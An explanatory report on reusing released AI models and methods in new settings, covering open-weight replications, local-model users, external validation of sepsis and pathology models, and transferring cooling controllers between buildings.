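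Open-R1, a project by the model-sharing company Hugging Face, set out to rebuild the missing pieces in public. Its first large dataset contained about 220,000 maths problems with solutions written by R1. The project therefore ran the released weights to fill the gap in the data, though it is often described as a replication from the paper. The small replications also depended on weights, since nearly all of them started from models such as Qwen that others had pre-trained and given away. DeepSeek later put the computing cost of R1's training at $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the model it started from. A university might raise $294,000 but would have trouble raising $6 million.

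### What the weights do not show

The replications also raised a problem that no one could solve with the weights alone. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated this kind of training on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model but gave the rewards at random. The model's score on a standard maths test still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Random rewards did little for Llama or Olmo 2. Something in Qwen's earlier training must have prepared it to improve after almost any further training, but Alibaba has not published the training data, so outsiders could only guess what it was. Some of the early successes with R1's method may therefore have been due more to Qwen than to the method.

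Researchers can look up or change the text Olmo was trained on. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang and colleagues (2024) continued training saved versions of the model with invented facts mixed into the text. The model retained a fact only if it came up often enough to be learned faster than it was forgotten. This would explain why models are unreliable on obscure subjects. The researchers could not have seen this learning and forgetting in a finished model.

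*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo and colleagues, 2025) needed Olmo's training text as well as its weights. Inside a model, each word becomes a long list of numbers, and sometimes a single simple formula turns the numbers for any country, for example, into the numbers for its capital. The weights were enough to find such formulas, but not to explain why only some relations had one. So the researchers counted how often the pairs of names appeared together in the training text, and found that a formula reliably existed once the pairs had occurred about 1,000 times.

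In a third example, *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer and colleagues, 2025) compared saved versions of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model. After the same fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did more than 2 per cent worse on several tests than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Extra pre-training seems to make a model's weights more sensitive to later changes. The difference is modest and may not carry over to much larger models, but a plant that downloads only the final version cannot try an earlier one.

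### Why people run models themselves, and what stops them

In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run open models on their own machines. From 52,518 posts written between March 2023 and January 2025, they selected 134 and analysed 2,270 of the comments. Most of the members they quote cared more about what they could do with a model than about definitions of openness. One called the source material for a language model "economically useless", because hardly anyone could afford to train on it.

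Control was a common reason for running a model locally. Some members had built tools on a hosted model that stopped working when the host changed it without notice. Others wanted to keep their data private, including one who used language models in therapy and could not send patients' words to a company. Members also liked being able to experiment without paying for each request, and many wanted models without the refusals that developers build in. (The risks of removing them belong with the question of what developers should release.)

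Many found the software hard to install and use, and thought open models were worse than closed ones, especially in languages other than English. They disagreed about cost. One member processed 8 billion tokens for $20 of electricity, when the cheapest host would have charged $400. Another calculated that an Apple computer would have to run at its limit for six years to pay for itself. Both could be right, since the first figure covers only electricity and the second includes the price of the computer.

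The forum also shows how much maintenance users have to do. A downloaded model never changes by itself, which is what the people with broken tools wanted, but the programs that run it do. New versions of popular programs sometimes could not open older model files, and one member made a separate version of KoboldCpp, a widely used program, to have something more stable. People shared compressed models without testing them, so nobody knew how much accuracy the models had lost. Members solved some of these problems together. When one of them published a promising fine-tuned model but couldn't afford to train larger versions, several others donated computing power.

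Lee and colleagues suggest that developers should do more of this work themselves, by making models compatible with common software on release day and testing official compressed versions. Moonshot AI and vLLM came close to that with Kimi K3. Users would still need to keep up with new models if developers did this. The developer of GLM released three versions between February and August 2026, and a LoRA correction made for one model generally doesn't work on the next. A factory that fine-tunes has to keep its examples and tests so it can repeat the work, or stay with a model that falls further behind newer ones.

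People on this forum had already decided that local models were worth some trouble, so the study can't show how common their reasons are among hospitals or factories. It also ends just after the release of R1, and open models have improved a great deal since. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, reports that open-weight models' share of the traffic through one commercial gateway, Vercel's, rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 56 per cent in August 2026. But customers of such a gateway send their requests to hosts, so many people who now use open weights have evidently decided to let somebody else find the hardware, install the software and keep the machines busy.

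## Testing whether a released model works in a new place

Comparing a copy of a model with the original tests whether the copy runs properly, but not whether the model works on a team's own patients or machines. The frozen-food plant's two-number model would run correctly on the bakery's computer and still give the bakery wrong predictions.

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Much of the best evidence on these shifts comes from medicine, because hospitals record what happened to their patients and many have tested the same few models.

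### How a new place can differ

A model's inputs may look different in a new place. Pathologists diagnose tumours from thin slices of stained tissue, and each hospital laboratory has its own staining routine. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut one tumour of each of 14 types into slices, sent the slices to 30 British hospitals for staining, and scanned them on three makes of scanner. The slices of each tumour were nearly identical, but the images varied visibly in hue and contrast, and one hospital's slides cover only a small part of that range. The colours grouped mainly by scanner.

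What the model predicts may also be more or less common in the new place. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared four American health systems and found sepsis in 2.2 per cent of hospital visits at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 7.1 per cent at Oregon Health & Science University.

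Even if the inputs and the frequency match, the relation between inputs and outcome can differ, as it did between the bakery and the frozen-food plant. The software company Epic Systems built its first sepsis model from cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis. Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan, who helped test the model, told Malcom in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that billing practice varies between hospitals and even between departments. Patients with the same temperature, pulse and blood results could therefore count as sepsis cases in one hospital but not in another.

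Shortcuts are harder to notice. If most of the cancer slides in the training data come from one hospital, a model can get good results by recognising that hospital's stain or scanner. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, describes a model that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch of tissue as normal because it came from a hospital that supplied mostly healthy tissue in training. A test on more slides from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because the shortcut would still give right answers.

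This also applies outside medicine. AlphaChip's weights may work better on Google's chip designs than on other companies', and a model that monitors a cooling plant or a machine may work only at the site where it was developed.

### The same model at two clinics

A change in how common a condition is can be enough to make a good model nearly useless. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80 per cent, meaning it raises an alarm for 80 of every 100 people with the condition, and a specificity of 90 per cent, meaning it raises no alarm for 90 of every 100 people without it. Two clinics each run the model on 1,000 people.

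| | Clinic where 20% have the condition | Clinic where 2% have it |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 160 | 16 |
| People without the condition | 800 | 980 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| All alarms | 240 | 114 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 67% | 14% |

If p is the frequency of the condition, the general formula is:

share right = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

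The developer could correctly quote 80 and 90 per cent to both clinics. But six out of seven alarms at the second clinic are false, and its staff may soon stop responding to them. The share of alarms that are correct, which doctors call the positive predictive value, depends on where the model is used as well as on the model itself, so a buyer can't rely on a figure from a brochure.

### External validation, step by step

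External validation means testing a finished model on data from a place that had no part in its development. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) shows most of the steps. The researchers tested Epic's second sepsis model on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham group. They had first trained the model on earlier patients from the same group, so they tested it at a later time rather than in a new place, but the procedure is much the same.

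The hospital first defines the use: which patients the model will cover, who will see its predictions, what they will do in response and exactly what counts as the outcome. The definition of the outcome can change the result a great deal. When Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same visits, they found sepsis in 1.2, 2.0 or 2.9 per cent of them, and the model's main accuracy score ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. A hospital that chose its definition after seeing the results could pick the one that made the model look best.

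It then collects data on local patients. It should include every eligible patient from some period, not just the clear-cut cases, and establish who had the condition without consulting the model. The number of people with the condition matters more than the total. Only 20 of 1,000 people at the second clinic have it, so a measured sensitivity of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 18 points. With 200 people who have the condition, the margin would be about 6 points, but the clinic would need 10,000 people to find that many.

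The next step is to run the model unchanged, with the same weights, the same data preparation and an alarm threshold fixed in advance. If the team adjusts anything after looking at the results, those patients have become training data and the team needs new patients for the test. Dutta and colleagues trained on about 250,000 visits from the first five months of 2023 and tested on visits from March to August 2024.

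The team can now measure discrimination, which is how well the model ranks people with the condition above people without it. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The patient with sepsis scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

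Calibration is whether the predicted risks match what happens. Of 100 people with a predicted risk of 20 per cent, about 20 should turn out to have the condition. A model can rank patients perfectly and still be badly calibrated: halving every predicted risk leaves the AUROC unchanged. To measure calibration, the team sorts patients into groups by predicted risk and works out

calibration error = Σ (share of patients in the group) × |average predicted risk − observed rate|

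Dutta and colleagues got an error of 0.05 with the definition of sepsis that the model was built for. Only 2.9 per cent of visits involved sepsis, so the typical error was larger than the average risk. Giving every patient a risk of 2.9 per cent would have produced an error of about zero, but it would not have distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it. The model's scores run from 0 to 100 but are not meant as percentages, so a nurse who read a score of 60 as a 60 per cent risk would be badly misled.

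A model can also do worse for some groups of patients than it does overall. In Boston, the AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. The overall figure was higher partly because in 68 per cent of visits the patient went home from the emergency department, and few of those patients had sepsis. The AUROC was similar across racial groups, from 0.88 to 0.92. The team could not draw any conclusions about women admitted from the obstetric unit, because only one of 1,397 had sepsis.

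If the results are good enough, the hospital runs the model silently, which means it makes live predictions alongside current practice but staff don't see them. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends using this stage to check for missing data, delays and types of patients the model does not cover, since these problems may not show up in a tidy file of past cases. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a British team testing chest X-ray software hid its output from radiologists so that a wrong prediction couldn't harm anyone's treatment, which is also why Dutta and colleagues hid the sepsis scores.

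Hiding a model's alerts from clinicians during a silent trial also keeps the alerts from skewing the results. A doctor who sees a sepsis alert may order a blood culture and antibiotics, and the usual research definition of sepsis counts those orders as evidence of infection, so the alert can make the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, because the hospitals they studied were already using the alerts. There is no agreed way to run a silent trial, however, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found that methods and reporting vary widely.

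Finally, the hospital decides whether to use the model as it is, choose another threshold, correct the predicted risks, fine-tune the model, restrict it to some patients or reject it. *The accuracy–utility gap* points out that external validation reveals a distribution shift while there is still time to do one of these things, but does not remove the shift.

Correcting the risks is easy if only the frequency has changed. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, and

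new odds = old odds × (odds of the condition here / odds of the condition there)

At the first clinic, 160 alarms were right and 80 were wrong, so the odds that an alarm was right were 2. The odds of having the condition are 200/800 = 0.25 at the first clinic and 20/980 = 0.0204 at the second. The odds that an alarm is right at the second clinic are therefore 2 × 0.0204 / 0.25 = 0.163, or a chance of 14 per cent, as in the table. This correction fails if the condition also looks different in the new place, or if the model has learned a shortcut.

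The choice of threshold depends on what staff do after an alarm. At one threshold in Boston, the model caught 82 per cent of sepsis cases, and staff would have had to check about nine patients to find each case. That may be acceptable if a nurse only has to look in on the patient, but not if every alarm leads to a course of antibiotics. Even with a suitable threshold, only a trial that compares care with and without the model can show whether patients are better off.

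### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's records software covers about half of all patients in the United States. In 2018 the company added a sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted. The model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk score. Epic had built and tested it on 405,000 patient encounters (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*) from three health systems (Healthcare Innovation, *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

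*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Andrew Wong and others, University of Michigan, 2021) covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The model calculated a score for each patient every 15 minutes. The team identified sepsis by the government's surveillance criteria or by diagnostic codes together with clinical signs. The model's AUC was 0.63.

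The team counted an alert whenever a score reached 6, which was within the range Epic recommended. Their figures give this breakdown of the hospital stays:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays. Its specificity was 83 per cent, and 12 per cent of the alerts were right.

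Epic replied that the team had tested a hypothetical set-up and skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. It said a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and recommended a higher one for ordinary doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but missed more than 67 per cent of the cases. It would not have changed the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

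The company also pointed out that the model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time. The Michigan team was disappointed by that number because it was only 7 per cent of the patients with sepsis. A hospital would have had to follow up 38 alerts for each of the 183 patients. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how quickly staff can dismiss the other 37 alerts.

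Singh told Malcom that the two sides had defined sepsis and its onset differently; he did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Epic had dated the onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised, which is of little use to them as an early warning. Antibiotics were also among its inputs. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports on a later study in which the model could not distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment.

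Results at other hospitals ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, as good as Epic had claimed, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A review by researchers at Northwell Health, covered by TechTarget, put the average at 0.65. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. A good result at one hospital was therefore weak evidence that the model would work at another.

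In 2022, Epic released a second version, which replaced the fixed weights with an ensemble of decision trees and let each hospital train the model on its own past patients. In Boston, Epic supplied the design, the list of inputs and the training settings, and the hospitals supplied the data. The second version was therefore closer to a method that each hospital carries out itself than to the finished set of weights Epic first released.

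Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 visits to four health systems. The second version had a higher AUROC in every system, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. To compare the systems fairly, the team set the threshold at each so that the model caught 60 per cent of the cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
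| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Alarms that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Michigan's alarms were right less often than MetroHealth's because the specificity was much lower at Michigan. Sepsis was more than twice as common there, which by itself would have made the alarms right more often. With MetroHealth's specificity, about 39 per cent of Michigan's alarms would have been right. Knowing the local frequency of a condition is therefore not enough to predict how a model will perform. The thresholds also differed. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases, and perhaps far fewer.

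The last row is about hospital workflow. During a patient's first hour, the model gives no reliable score until a blood count comes back. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour without a blood count, so the published accuracy doesn't cover them. At Michigan, these patients made up nearly a third of all sepsis cases.

Local training probably contributed to the improvement, but Epic also changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis at the same time. All four health systems had trained the new version on their own patients, so Wong and colleagues could not say how it would perform without local training. Their study also did not measure whether fewer patients died. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

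Singh concluded in 2021 that hospitals needed more open-source models, which outsiders could test easily. Epic replied that its customers had "complete transparency" into the model. But only customers have it, and hospitals had been using the first version for about three years before the Michigan results appeared.

### Do pathology models recognise the disease or the hospital?

Anyone can test a model with open weights, and researchers have done so with pathology foundation models. Developers train these models on collections of up to millions of tissue slides. The model turns each small patch of a slide image into a long list of numbers, and a hospital can train a simple classifier on those numbers with far fewer slides of its own. This makes the models attractive to hospitals that can't train one from scratch, provided the numbers reflect the tissue itself rather than which laboratory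 prepared the slide.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, checked ten publicly available models. They took 2,000 patches that covered five types of cancer and five sources of tissue, mostly hospitals and research suppliers. For each patch they found the 50 others whose numbers were most similar, and calculated

robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same source

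If a typical patch had 30 neighbours with the same cancer type and 40 from the same source, the index would be 0.75. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's numbers correctly identified a patch's source 99.3 per cent of the time, but its cancer type only 83 per cent of the time.

That comparison makes the models look slightly worse than they are, since every patch shows its laboratory's colouring but some may not contain enough tissue detail to show the cancer type. A model could also record the hospital without this affecting the diagnosis. So de Jong and colleagues examined the similar-looking patches that a classifier had relied on when it chose the wrong cancer type. If the hospital made no difference, a fifth of those patches would have come from the same hospital as the misclassified patch. With Phikon-v2, more than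 95 per cent of the most similar ones did.

In June 2026, BIFOLD, Aignostics (a pathology company) and others published a larger study. Their public benchmark, PathoROB, contains around 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres. All 20 models tested had the weakness, and the hospital a patch came from could be identified from the models' numbers with 88 to 98 per cent accuracy. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on a revised index, and that models with more training data tended to score higher. Aignostics sells a competing model and advertises its PathoROB results, but the data and code are public, so its rivals can check the results.

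Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, created shortcuts on purpose to find out how much damage they do. They used slides from two hospitals at a time and varied how strongly hospital and diagnosis were associated in the training slides. They measured this association with Cramér's V, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if the hospital fully predicts the diagnosis. With 100 benign and 100 malignant slides, V is 0.5 if one hospital supplied 75 of the benign slides and 25 of the malignant ones. In the test slides V was always 0, so recognizing the hospital did not help a classifier predict the diagnosis.

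Accuracy fell as V rose, across models and four sets of skin, breast and lung slides. Averaged over the whole range of V, the best model, CONCH, got 85.0 per cent and KAIKO got 67.3 per cent with the same kind of classifier. CONCH learned from text as well as images, and BIFOLD also found that models trained on both depended less on which hospital the slides came from. Data as lopsided as V = 1 can arise by accident if a cancer centre supplies the tumours and a general hospital supplies the healthy tissue.

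### Remedies for hospital signatures

The easiest remedies correct either the colours of the images or the numbers the model produces, without changing the model itself. BIFOLD reports that such corrections can reduce errors substantially, though not completely. Carretero and colleagues got worse results with ComBat, a standard method that estimates how each hospital shifts and stretches the numbers and then removes the effect. The score fell in 34 of their 48 combinations of model, classifier and dataset, and the changes ranged from a gain of 7.8 points on one set of breast slides to a loss of 8.5 on another. If one hospital supplied most of the cancer cases, part of the difference between the hospitals is due to cancer, and a correction can easily remove some of that too.

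In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) at the company Waiv fine-tuned ten models and raised their average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. Before fine-tuning, the numbers Phikon-v2 produced for lymph-node tissue from five Dutch hospitals fell into groups that partly matched the hospitals and did not match the presence of cancer at all. Afterwards they grouped by cancer and hardly by hospital. None of the five hospitals had contributed to the fine-tuning, so this is good evidence that the improvement carries over to new places.

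Fine-tuning did not work equally well for every model, and the older Phikon reached only 0.63. Waiv also advertises a 43 per cent improvement, but that figure is based on the models' rankings. The underlying scores rose modestly, for example from 54.9 to 56.6 on a set of 63 diagnostic and prognostic tasks. Waiv has released two of the ten fine-tuned models, and it could make them only because other developers had released the original weights.

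A hospital can also add a few slides from elsewhere to its own training set. Chai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the 14 tumour types using 835 slides, all from the Royal National Orthopaedic Hospital in London. They tested the classifiers on other slides from that hospital and on 813 slides stained at 74 institutions. Adding 121 outside slides to the training set significantly improved results on outside slides for four of the seven models, but three models did slightly worse on the London hospital's slides.

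### Good and bad transfer

The same study contains a model that needed little help. These are the average accuracies across the tumour types before the team added any outside slides:

| Model | Slides from the home hospital | Slides from 74 institutions |
|---|---|---|
| TITAN | 93% | 87% |
| Virchow | 92% | 86% |
| UNI-v2 | 94% | 84% |
| CONCH-v1.5 | 91% | 74% |
| ResNet50 | 82% | 47% |

A hospital that looked only at results on its own data would have no reason to prefer TITAN to UNI-v2, and might have thought ResNet50 a bit weak but usable. On data from elsewhere, ResNet50 was wrong more often than right. It was the only model not pre-trained on tissue from other places. The others had started from large, varied collections, so the London hospital's staining was one of many styles they were trained on.

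Variety in the training data cannot be the whole explanation, because CONCH-v1.5 had it too and lost 17 points. TITAN combines the patches of a slide into one description, and these descriptions grouped by diagnosis with hardly any trace of the scanner. UNI-v2 describes each patch separately, and the scanner could still be identified from its output. CONCH's poor result also suggests that a ranking from one test may not hold in another, since an earlier version came first in the test by Carretero and colleagues. The tumours, the hospitals and the version of CONCH were all different, and any of these could have changed the ranking.

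Language models have a similar problem with languages that are rare in their training text. In *MMLU-ProX*, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on the same exam questions in 13 languages. Language models drafted the translations and human experts checked them. The best models answered over 70 per cent correctly in English but only around 40 per cent in Swahili, which tens of millions of people speak. Since the questions were the same, the drop came from the language. Models have improved a great deal since early 2025, so the gap has probably narrowed.

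A Kenyan clinic could not rely on a model's score on exam questions in English, or even in translation. The clinic's patients describe their symptoms in everyday Swahili, often mixed with English, and ask about medicines and services that an exam written for English speakers does not cover. To find out how often the model is wrong, the clinic would need a few hundred real patient questions with answers from its own staff.

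## Adapting a model or a method to another industrial site

Industrial sites differ at least as much as hospitals do. Two cooling plants may have different pumps, sensor positions and weather. An operator who wants to use AI that worked elsewhere can take the trained model, use the method to train a new one, or do something in between. Google's engineers faced this choice early because they wanted one cooling system to work in many data centres.

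### Cooling Google's data centres

Evans and Gao (2016) reported in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* that neural networks had cut the energy used to cool a live Google data centre by 40 per cent. The engineers trained the networks on readings that thousands of sensors had already recorded, such as temperatures, pump speeds and power. One group of networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Two other groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could avoid recommending settings that would push the plant outside its limits.

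The 40 per cent saving applies only to cooling. It cut the overhead, meaning all the energy that doesn't go to the computers, by 15 per cent. If a data centre uses 100 units of energy for its computers and 20 for everything else, including 7.5 for cooling, then cutting cooling energy by 40 per cent saves 3 units. That reduces total energy use by 2.5 per cent, which is still a lot of electricity for a company of Google's size.

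Evans and Gao warned that every data centre has its own architecture and environment, and that a model tuned to one "may not be applicable to another". They promised to explain their work in "an upcoming publication", so that operators of other data centres and industrial plants could benefit.

Two years later, another blog post, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), described a version that controlled the cooling directly in several data centres, where the first had only made recommendations to staff. Its savings grew from 12 per cent to about 30 per cent in nine months, while the number of training examples rose from roughly 12 million to over 80 million. The engineers deliberately limited it to a narrower range of settings for safety, which reduced the energy savings somewhat. The post explains the safety measures well, but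 it doesn't describe the design of the networks or mention any code, data or weights.

Google researchers did publish a full method for cooling data centres, though a different and simpler one. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) summarises this work by Lazic and colleagues. Their controller varies fan speeds and water flow at random within safe limits, fits a linear model to the results, and uses that model to choose its next settings. *Towards a Systematic Survey for Carbon Neutral Data Centers* (2021) describes what appears to be the same controller and reports that it could run a data centre safely after only a few hours of exploration. An operator elsewhere could copy the method from the paper without needing Google's numbers.

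*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) is the closest thing to the promised publication. It describes in detail a system for commercial buildings whose core algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres. For the original system, it cites only the 2018 blog post, which suggests that no fuller account existed. DeepMind does not appear to have released the weights or training data of either system.

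### One algorithm, two buildings

DeepMind and Google tested the 2022 system with Trane, a company that makes building management systems, at a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At both sites, the system controlled the chiller plant, which cools the water that in turn cools the air. Running such a plant efficiently involves trade-offs between machines. For example, the system sometimes made the cooling towers work harder, because the colder water they produced saved more energy in the chillers than the extra work used.

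Every five minutes the controller takes 50 sensor readings and considers up to 100,000 combinations of 12 controls, such as temperature targets and whether to switch a pump on. For each combination, its networks make 25 predictions. One is energy use and the other 24 are quantities that must stay within limits. The controller discards any combination that it expects to break a limit and scores the rest:

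score = predicted energy + α × disagreement between the networks

The controller picks the combination with the lowest score, and α sets how cautious it is. Suppose the networks predict 500 kilowatts for one combination but differ by 40, and predict 520 for another but differ by only 5. With α = 1, the scores are 540 and 525, so the controller picks the second. Occasionally it tries a combination for which the predictions differ widely, to learn from the result.

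The system retrained its networks every day on all the training examples collected so far. Each site produced about 10,000 examples a month. At that rate, one site would take more than 600 years to collect the 80 million examples that Google's data centres had in 2018.

To measure the savings, the engineers alternated daily between the AI and Trane's own controller for three months. They left out the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The AI used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. Luo and colleagues think an average plant would save more, because Trane's controller had been retuned before the test. But the savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, and the tests took place as the seasons were changing, so savings over a full year might be lower.

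The algorithm could be reused at other sites because it needs only a list of sensors and controls, a set of limits and a quantity to minimise. The engineers wrote these into a configuration file for each site. The weights record how one plant responds. A weight that multiplies the water temperature at the third chiller has no use in a building with only two. Even at one site, the right values change because dirt slowly makes chillers less efficient until someone cleans them. The weights therefore had to be learned at each building, just as the bakery had to find its own w and b.

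A configuration file was far from enough, however. The engineers also made many changes by hand:

- They chose 50 of 176 available sensor readings, and gave different predictions different subsets of them.
- They wrote down 59 limits on the controls and 24 on the readings, then relaxed some after finding that the limits occasionally left no permitted action at all.
- They used a fixed rule to decide how many chillers to run, because the network planned 15 minutes ahead and a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours.
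- They hid controls that had no effect in the current mode, for example when cold weather let the plant cool water without running the chillers' compressors.
- They found sensors that had stuck, jumped or reported in the wrong units. A checklist from the first site made this much quicker at the second.
- They built a few dozen tests of whether the networks had learned basic facts about the plant, such as that running too many chillers at low demand wastes energy.

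Those tests exposed a serious problem with the data. Trane's controller followed fixed rules, so many of its settings hardly ever changed. The networks learned to predict energy use quite well from the weather and demand alone, without using the settings, so they were useless for choosing them. Selecting the inputs carefully helped, and so did training only on data from the periods when the AI was in control, although there was only about a tenth as much of it. A factory with ten years of logs may therefore have very little of the data that a learned controller needs.

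Luo and colleagues could not measure how much each change contributed, because testing them separately would have taken too long. They concluded that no off-the-shelf algorithm would have worked without substantial modification. An operator who starts from their paper will avoid many of their mistakes but should expect to make some of these decisions again.

### Controllers that should work in any building

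Several groups are now trying to avoid this work by training one controller on many simulated buildings. If the buildings are varied enough, the controller might learn what they have in common and adapt to each new building on its own.

In *Building2Building*, Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026) generated 6,000 simulated buildings of six types. They trained a separate controller for each of 100 houses and compared these with general controllers trained on other houses. The controllers trained for each house did best. The general controllers did better when given facts such as the floor area and year of construction. They usually kept the temperature near its target, but failed badly in a few of the 100 houses. An owner of many buildings would want to know in advance in which buildings a general controller would fail.

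A house in this collection has 2 controls and a medium-sized office has 36, so a neural network with a fixed number of inputs and outputs can't run both. Taboga and colleagues avoided this problem by treating each room and machine as a separate item, much as a language model treats words. They trained one controller on shops, restaurants and two kinds of office, then tested it on 20 buildings that weren't in its training data. It beat a conventional controller in some of them. But its only goal was to hold the right temperature, so the result isn't evidence that it would save energy.

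Domain randomisation varies the simulator itself. In *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, Boitel and Zhang (2026) described a room and its heating with 25 numbers, including how much heat the room stores and how efficient the heat pump is. At the start of each practice run, the program drew a new set of numbers, favouring realistic combinations. These were withheld from the controller, which had to infer how the room behaved from its recent readings. It could change only the thermostat's target temperature, which most heating systems allow.

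The table gives the resulting costs, scaled so that a fixed thermostat setting costs 100 in each column. These costs include penalties for discomfort and for running the equipment at its limit.

| | Original room | Different room | Three connected rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed thermostat setting | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Controller trained only on the original room | 27 | 82 | Not tested |
| Controller trained on varied rooms | 30 | 40 | 32 |
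| Controller given a model of the rooms | Not compared | 27 | 28 |

Training on varied rooms made the controller slightly worse in the original room and much better in the different one. The last row shows that local knowledge still helps. In the different room, a controller with an exact physical model had a cost about a third lower than the one trained on varied rooms. Few owners have such a model, and Boitel and Zhang hope to avoid having to make one for every building.

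Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT*, used physics to help a model transfer. Their system predicts indoor temperatures, and training penalises predictions that break a heat balance:

heat storage × rate of temperature change = heat from other rooms + outdoors + sunlight + people + air conditioning

The equation has the same form in every building, and the system learns the coefficients from data. In simulations of conditions like those it had trained on, the system used 7.3 per cent less energy than the best alternative and caused 30.2 per cent less discomfort. Yang and colleagues also moved it between summer and winter and between Stockholm and Arizona, and report that it performed only slightly worse.

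An open competition is now testing the idea more strictly. *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues, 2026) gives entrants six simulated buildings to train on and lets them generate more. The organisers score each entry on six hidden buildings with weather from five new places, for 30 days each. Comfort has a weight of 60 per cent, and energy costs and carbon emissions have 20 per cent each. A controller receives the floor plan and a list of equipment only when the test begins. The organisers supply four conventional controllers for comparison, and none is best everywhere. Entries close on 15 January 2027 and trials at four real sites will follow, so building owners can't yet learn anything about real savings from the competition.

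### What has happened in real buildings

Most research in this field relies on simulations. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) says that evidence from deployment has not kept up with the algorithms, and Taboga and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred field trials that found inconsistent savings.

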